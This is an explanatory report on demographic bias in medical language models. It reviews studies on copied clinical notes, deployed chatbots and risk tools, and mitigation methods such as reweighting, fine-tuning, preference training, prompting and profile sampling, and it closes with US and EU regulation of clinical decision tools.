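Copying could keep a biased sentence in a patient's notes long after it was first written. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from another author. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that the median share of repeated text in a note rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. Much of this repetition is harmless, as templates supplied 55.9% of the text in 2018 and staff copied 14.7%.

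If a sentence has a 50% chance of being copied from each note into the next, it will appear in two notes on average. At 90%, it will appear in ten. Copying by people is well documented, but nobody has measured that chance for a biased sentence written by a model, so the spread of a model's bias through later records is conjecture.

### Evidence from deployment

The clearest result from real clinics is a null result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers could distinguish physicians' notes on patients who had used it from notes on patients who had not only slightly better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the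 chatbot's assessments, but an overall comparison could still miss a change that affected only one demographic group.

Social workers have used algorithms for longer, although these tools usually produce a risk score instead of text. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child protection workers had access to such a tool when deciding which families to investigate. When workers had access, child injuries fell by 29% and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance. The workers also looked more carefully at other information the tool had highlighted, rather than simply following the score.

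*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found that caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match the score. They objected that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context. Workers can make that objection when they can compare the score with the case file, but it is much harder when they have read only a model's summary of the case.

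## What reduces the bias at each stage

A developer can reduce the bias by changing the text a model learns from or by training the model further. A hospital or teacher using a finished product can usually change only the prompt, the patient details in it, and how people check the answers.

### Source text

Rebalancing gives some text more weight in training so that each group's share matches a chosen target. If a group's selection rate is $s_g$, multiplying the weight of its text by $1/s_g$ cancels the selection. In the earlier example of 60 White and 12 Black patients, the notes identified six patients of each race. Giving the six notes that identify White patients five times the weight of the six that identify Black patients restores the clinic's ratio of five to one.

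Extra weight adds no new patients. Statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted notes that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With six weights of 5 and six of 1, the effective sample size is 36² / 156, or about eight notes instead of 12. The reduction is larger where studies included almost no one from a group. To make up for low enrolment in the cancer drug trials, each Black participant would have to count 3.7 times as much as each White one, so an unusual side effect in one Black patient would count as nearly four cases.

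*EQPO* (2025) applies reweighting later, during reinforcement learning, to clinical models that read both images and text. It weights each training case based on how well its patient group is represented, how hard the case is and which dataset it came from. The models had much smaller gaps in accuracy between groups, with no reported loss of overall accuracy. Fairness got worse during training with the comparison methods.

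Developers can also add identity-swapped copies. For every passage about a woman with a disease, they add the same passage about a man, so the text no longer links the disease to either sex. This also removes true links. Women make up about 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis, but in a fully swapped corpus they would make up 50%, and the corpus would include men with pre-eclampsia. Partial swapping avoids some of this. If 94 of 100 multiple sclerosis cases in a corpus were about women, rewriting 18 of them to be about men would bring the share of women to 76%. But those 18 cases would still contain symptoms and test results recorded in women, which matters if the disease differs between the sexes.

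Documenting a corpus helps other people find its gaps, though it doesn't change the model. Maslenkova and colleagues published a table showing the composition of their medical corpus. Clinical guidelines supplied only about 0.03 billion of the 89 billion tokens, and the team kept only English-language documents. The table doesn't include the race or sex of the patients in those documents, which anyone trying to rebalance the corpus would need.

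Careful selection of sources did not make the models neutral either. Two of the three models trained on this corpus leaned towards prescribing more pain medication, including opioids, for patients labelled American Indian or Middle Eastern. A developer who tested only tone would have missed this bias, because the models showed no significant shift in tone from the original Wikipedia text when they continued sentences about men and women.

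### Fine-tuning towards a stated distribution

Post-training often narrows the range of a model's outputs, but training on the right examples can reverse this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests the simplest version of this approach, which is to collect real answers from the population the model should imitate and train the model to predict them.

The paper measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a target distribution $p$ and a model's distribution $q$,

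$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

If 66% of real arthritis patients are women, two patients drawn at random have the same sex with probability 0.66² + 0.34², or 0.55. If a model makes 97% of its arthritis patients women, the probability is 0.94. The collision ratio $R$ is the model's probability divided by the real one, which here is 1.7. $R$ is above 1 when the model's patients vary too little and below 1 when they vary too much.

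Training on a limited sample can leave a model on either side of 1. Let $b$ be the average error in the model's probabilities over many training runs on fresh samples. Then the expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\text{variance between runs} + \sum_a b(a)^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)\right]$$

The variance and the squared error can only raise the ratio. The last term raises it if the model errs towards answers that are already common, and lowers it if the model errs away from them. If training leaves the share of women at 80% on average, the squared error is 0.039 and the last term is 0.090, so the ratio is 1.23, ignoring variance between runs. If the share is 55% instead, the last term is −0.070, which outweighs the squared error of 0.024, and the ratio falls to 0.92.

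The paper also proves a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model, which this kind of training reduces. In the proof, drawing two independent answers doubles the divergence, and Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the chance that they match (the collision probability) can differ between the target and the model. The limit is loose, since the collision probabilities in the arthritis example differ by 0.39 while the formula allows 0.76. But as training brings the divergence towards zero, the gap in variety has to disappear too.

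In the first experiment, the researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. The models erred in both directions, as the formula predicts. In the second experiment, which is closer to inventing patients, four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the target.

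Fine-tuning on too few examples can make the bias worse. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started with nearly the right variety, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred suitable cases could therefore get less varied simulated patients than the original model would have produced.

The third experiment used computer programs. Two programs are almost never identical, so the researchers measured how similar they were instead of whether they matched. Vignettes would need the same approach. Two of the four models began with too little variety and two with too much, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the variety among human programmers.

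None of the experiments used clinical text, and a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right mix of patients. If the target is for 66% of arthritis patients to be women, a model that made 34% of them women would have the same collision probability. Anyone using the method for patients should also check each group's share. Developers need access to the model's internal numbers and a sample they trust. Fine-tuning on records from a clinic that few poor patients reach would teach the model to leave poor patients out.

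### Preference training for equal answers

Fine-tuning of that kind affects who appears in the text. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) tried to change how a model advises different patients. They trained models to answer a question that mentioned a patient's sex, race or ethnicity as if it hadn't been mentioned. They began with about 1,500 medical questions that mentioned no identity, and a stronger teacher model, Gemini, answered each one. Software then picked a sex, race or ethnicity at random from a list, the teacher worked it into the question, and the model in training answered the new version twice. The answer closer in meaning to the teacher's original answer became the preferred one.

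Training on each pair then reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer to the question $x$, $y_l$ is the other one, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable per token than the other.

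Before this training, one of the four models, Llama 3-OpenBioLLM, had gaps between groups of more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions about scans, and the largest was 35 points. Training narrowed the gaps for all four models, and significant differences in a triage task disappeared. The method worked almost as well when a model acted as its own teacher. Poulain and colleagues found no major loss of accuracy on 500 questions about medical research abstracts, but a test of that size could miss a drop of a few points, and accuracy on abstracts is a poor measure of accuracy on patient cases.

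The method's main drawback is that it treats every effect of identity as an error. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that answers to 91% of identity-swapped question pairs should not differ. A difference may be right for up to 9% of pairs, and preference training would suppress it. Poulain and colleagues recommend checking every question for justified differences first, which takes clinicians' time. The palliative care graders also disagreed significantly about how often answers were biased, so different reviewers would probably produce different training sets.

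*FairLLaVA* (2026) fine-tunes models that read medical images so that their internal representations carry less information about the patient's group, without using identity-swapped questions. On chest X-ray reports and questions about skin images, it scored better than earlier methods on measures that combine quality with evenness between groups. It carries a similar risk, because some of the information it removes may be clinically useful.

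### Prompts

Changing the prompt takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the results are inconsistent. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, compared plain prompts, prompts with worked examples, and prompts that also explained the reasoning step by step. They report that the step-by-step prompts reduced bias in decisions about pain relief. But *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which used complex cases from a medical journal, concluded that prompts alone are not enough and that their effect varies by model and patient group. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) adds similar past cases to the prompt, but tests this on only one model.

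One reason for the inconsistency is that models err in different directions. In the pain study, Meditron was less likely to give Hispanic women pain medication in three types of case, while Palmyra-Med was more likely to give it to them in another. An instruction that corrected one model could increase the other's bias. Direct instructions to be fair have also backfired. For example, GPT-4 began to over-represent women and Black patients in every disease.

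The largest recent test of prompts is a radiology study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026). It took 286 published quiz cases and wrote each one for men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. With each of three prompts, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version three times from a written description of the images and three times from the images themselves. They produced 123,552 responses in total. The basic prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis, the "self-consistency" prompt told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the third told it to think step by step.

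| Prompt | Comparisons between groups | Significant differences in accuracy | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 10 | about 5 |
| Self-consistency | 96 | 4 | about 5 |
| Step by step | 96 | 0 | about 5 |

Overall accuracy was about the same with all three prompts, so the only drawback of step-by-step prompting seems to be longer answers. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that it may reduce bias, but the last column of the table weakens that conclusion. They ran 288 tests and did not correct for that number. If there were no real effects, about 14 of the tests would be significant by chance, and they found 14. None of the 14 would remain significant after a standard correction.

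The uneven split between the prompts is still interesting. If the comparisons were independent, ten or more results would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and none less than 1% of the time. But they are not independent, because a run of poor answers about one group affects every comparison that includes the group, so chance results tend to cluster. For instance, three of the four self-consistency results come from the same model's diagnoses of men.

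Counting significant results also hides how similar the gaps were. With the basic prompt, GPT-5's odds of a correct diagnosis from images were 0.90 times as high for Black women as for White women, a barely significant difference (P = 0.0496). With the step-by-step prompt, its odds of a correct diagnosis from text were 0.89 times as high for Asian women as for Asian men, which was not significant (P = 0.08). The largest gap in accuracy was 3.5 percentage points with the basic prompt and 2.8 points with the step-by-step prompt. Researchers would have to test whether the gaps changed to show that a prompt reduces bias, and they would need equivalence tests like those in the pain audit to show equal treatment.

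Comparing accuracy across groups can miss some biases. A model could be wrong equally often about men and women but miss cancers in one sex and raise false alarms in the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model's explanation may also include added assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or adherence to treatment without changing its final answer.

Horiuchi and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets clinicians spot bias themselves. The triage experiment with teams of models casts doubt on this, because the written explanations never mentioned race, even when the race label had changed the rating.

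### Hiding the patient's identity

A model cannot treat patients differently because of their demographic group if nothing in the record reveals that group. In the Boston triage records, removing the name, age and sex eliminated nearly all the changes in Gemini's ratings, and DeepSeek's changes no longer went mainly against women. Removing those details also made the two versions of each record identical, so the result doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate.

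Removing demographic details from a record can reduce accuracy, because the right care sometimes depends on them. Suppose a test is worth doing when the chance of a disease is above 4%, and that among patients with certain symptoms the chance is 6% for women and 1% for men. If half of these patients are women and the record hides their sex, everyone appears to have a 3.5% chance. The model then treats both sexes the same, but nobody gets the test, including the women who need it.

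Removing a patient's demographic group from a record may not hide it, because other details can together reveal it. Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients, and three independent details are each three times as common in its members' notes as in other patients' notes. If a record contains all three, the odds that the patient belongs to the group rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. Real notes contain many such details, including the use of an interpreter, country of birth and diseases that are more common in one group. *Beyond Accuracy* cites research in which software recognised patients' race from medical images. When *EQPO* sorted unlabelled cases into clusters, the clusters matched demographic details that the researchers had hidden.

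Removing more details would make the patient harder to identify but would also remove more medical information. A sickle cell diagnosis is a strong clue to ancestry, but a doctor needs it to treat the patient. For many tasks, it is better to keep only the facts that bear on the decision. A prompt about abdominal pain can state that the patient could be pregnant without giving her name or race.

A hospital could also run each case with and without the identity details and send any disagreement to a clinician. This doubles the computation and produces many false alarms. At Claude Haiku 4.5's noise floor of 8.7%, about 87 of every 1,000 decisions would differ even if identity had no effect.

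### Drawing the patient from a table

Stating in the prompt how common a disease is in each group can correct a model's facts, but it is unlikely to make the mix of patients it invents match those figures. GPT-4o could not follow a stated 70/30 split, and a model told that 76% of patients with multiple sclerosis are women may likewise write about a woman every time.

Ordinary software can make the random choice instead, before the model writes anything. Hypertension in China is a good example because the Chinese study of invented patients gives national figures.

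1. Choose the population, here adults in China who have hypertension.
2. Find each group's share of it, ideally for combinations of characteristics.
3. Have software assign a sex, education, income and insurance status to each case.
4. Put the assigned profile in the prompt, for example "Write a teaching case about a woman with hypertension who has little schooling and a low income."
5. Check that the finished case matches the profile, and if it doesn't, try again with the same profile.

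The final step matters because drawing a new profile after a failure would reintroduce the model's bias. If the model often failed to write about women, the software would replace some of them with men.

| Characteristic | Real share | Cases in a set of 200 | Share when Ernie chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.4% | 85 | 79.2% |
| Low education | 79.5% | 159 | 90.9% |
| Low income | 78.5% | 157 | 94.8% |
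| No insurance | 0.5% | 1 | 4.6% |

The third column assumes fixed quotas. If the software drew each patient at random, a set of 200 would usually contain between 71 and 98 men and would have a 37% chance of containing no uninsured patients. Quotas are therefore better for small sets. A teacher who wants students to meet more than one uninsured patient can raise that quota.

Separate figures for each demographic trait don't show how often the traits occur together. If software drew education and income independently, 17% of the patients would have little schooling but not a low income. Given the separate national figures, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 21.5%, and only a table that combines education and income can show what it is. Age and sex also need a combined table for diseases that affect men and women at different ages.

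This method needs no access to the model and costs little once someone has found the figures. Its accuracy on group shares follows from arithmetic, provided the model sticks to the profile. But it corrects only part of the text. The probability of a particular case about a member of a particular group is

$$P(\text{group}, \text{text} \mid \text{disease}) = P(\text{group} \mid \text{disease}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{group}, \text{disease})$$

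and the table replaces only the first factor on the right. The model still decides what a poor patient's life is like, and it could make every one of them forget their tablets. Stating the identity in the prompt might even encourage such stereotypes, so the set still needs a comparison of how the cases describe each group.

### What the law requires

The most specific American duty is in section 92.210 of the rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (Federal Register, 2024). It bars federally funded health programmes from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that the definition covers software and even paper triage flowcharts, if they support clinical decisions that affect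 patient care. A model that suggests a diagnosis clearly fits the definition, while one that only writes practice cases for students probably does not.

Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The rule sets no numerical limit on differences between groups. The American College of Radiology reported that the enforcement plans of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had become less clear because of changed priorities, a major reorganisation at the department and the removal of some online compliance resources.

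The duty was still in force in mid-2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The government's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions. The ruling still narrows the section's reach, because the government can no longer use the rule's gender identity provisions against a tool that treats transgender patients differently.

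A more recent change could matter more for race. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, which cover discrimination by race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact is a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, which describes most bias in language models. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change took effect immediately, without public comment. The Title VI statute itself is unchanged, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from that statute, so a hospital's liability for unintended racial bias is now less certain.

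A separate rule, adopted in 2024, required developers of certified record software to inform users about predictive tools, including how the developers had assessed the tools' fairness. In October 2026 the government issued a final rule that cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described it as much less sweeping than the original proposal. The text of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), includes a part on decision support. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, 60 days after publication, and some amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

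The European Union's AI Act gives developers more of the responsibility. It classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee the systems and monitor how they perform. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which would be impossible if that data were hidden in every record.

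Under the Act's 2024 text, the high-risk duties applied to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals and developers may have to comply later than the 2024 text required.
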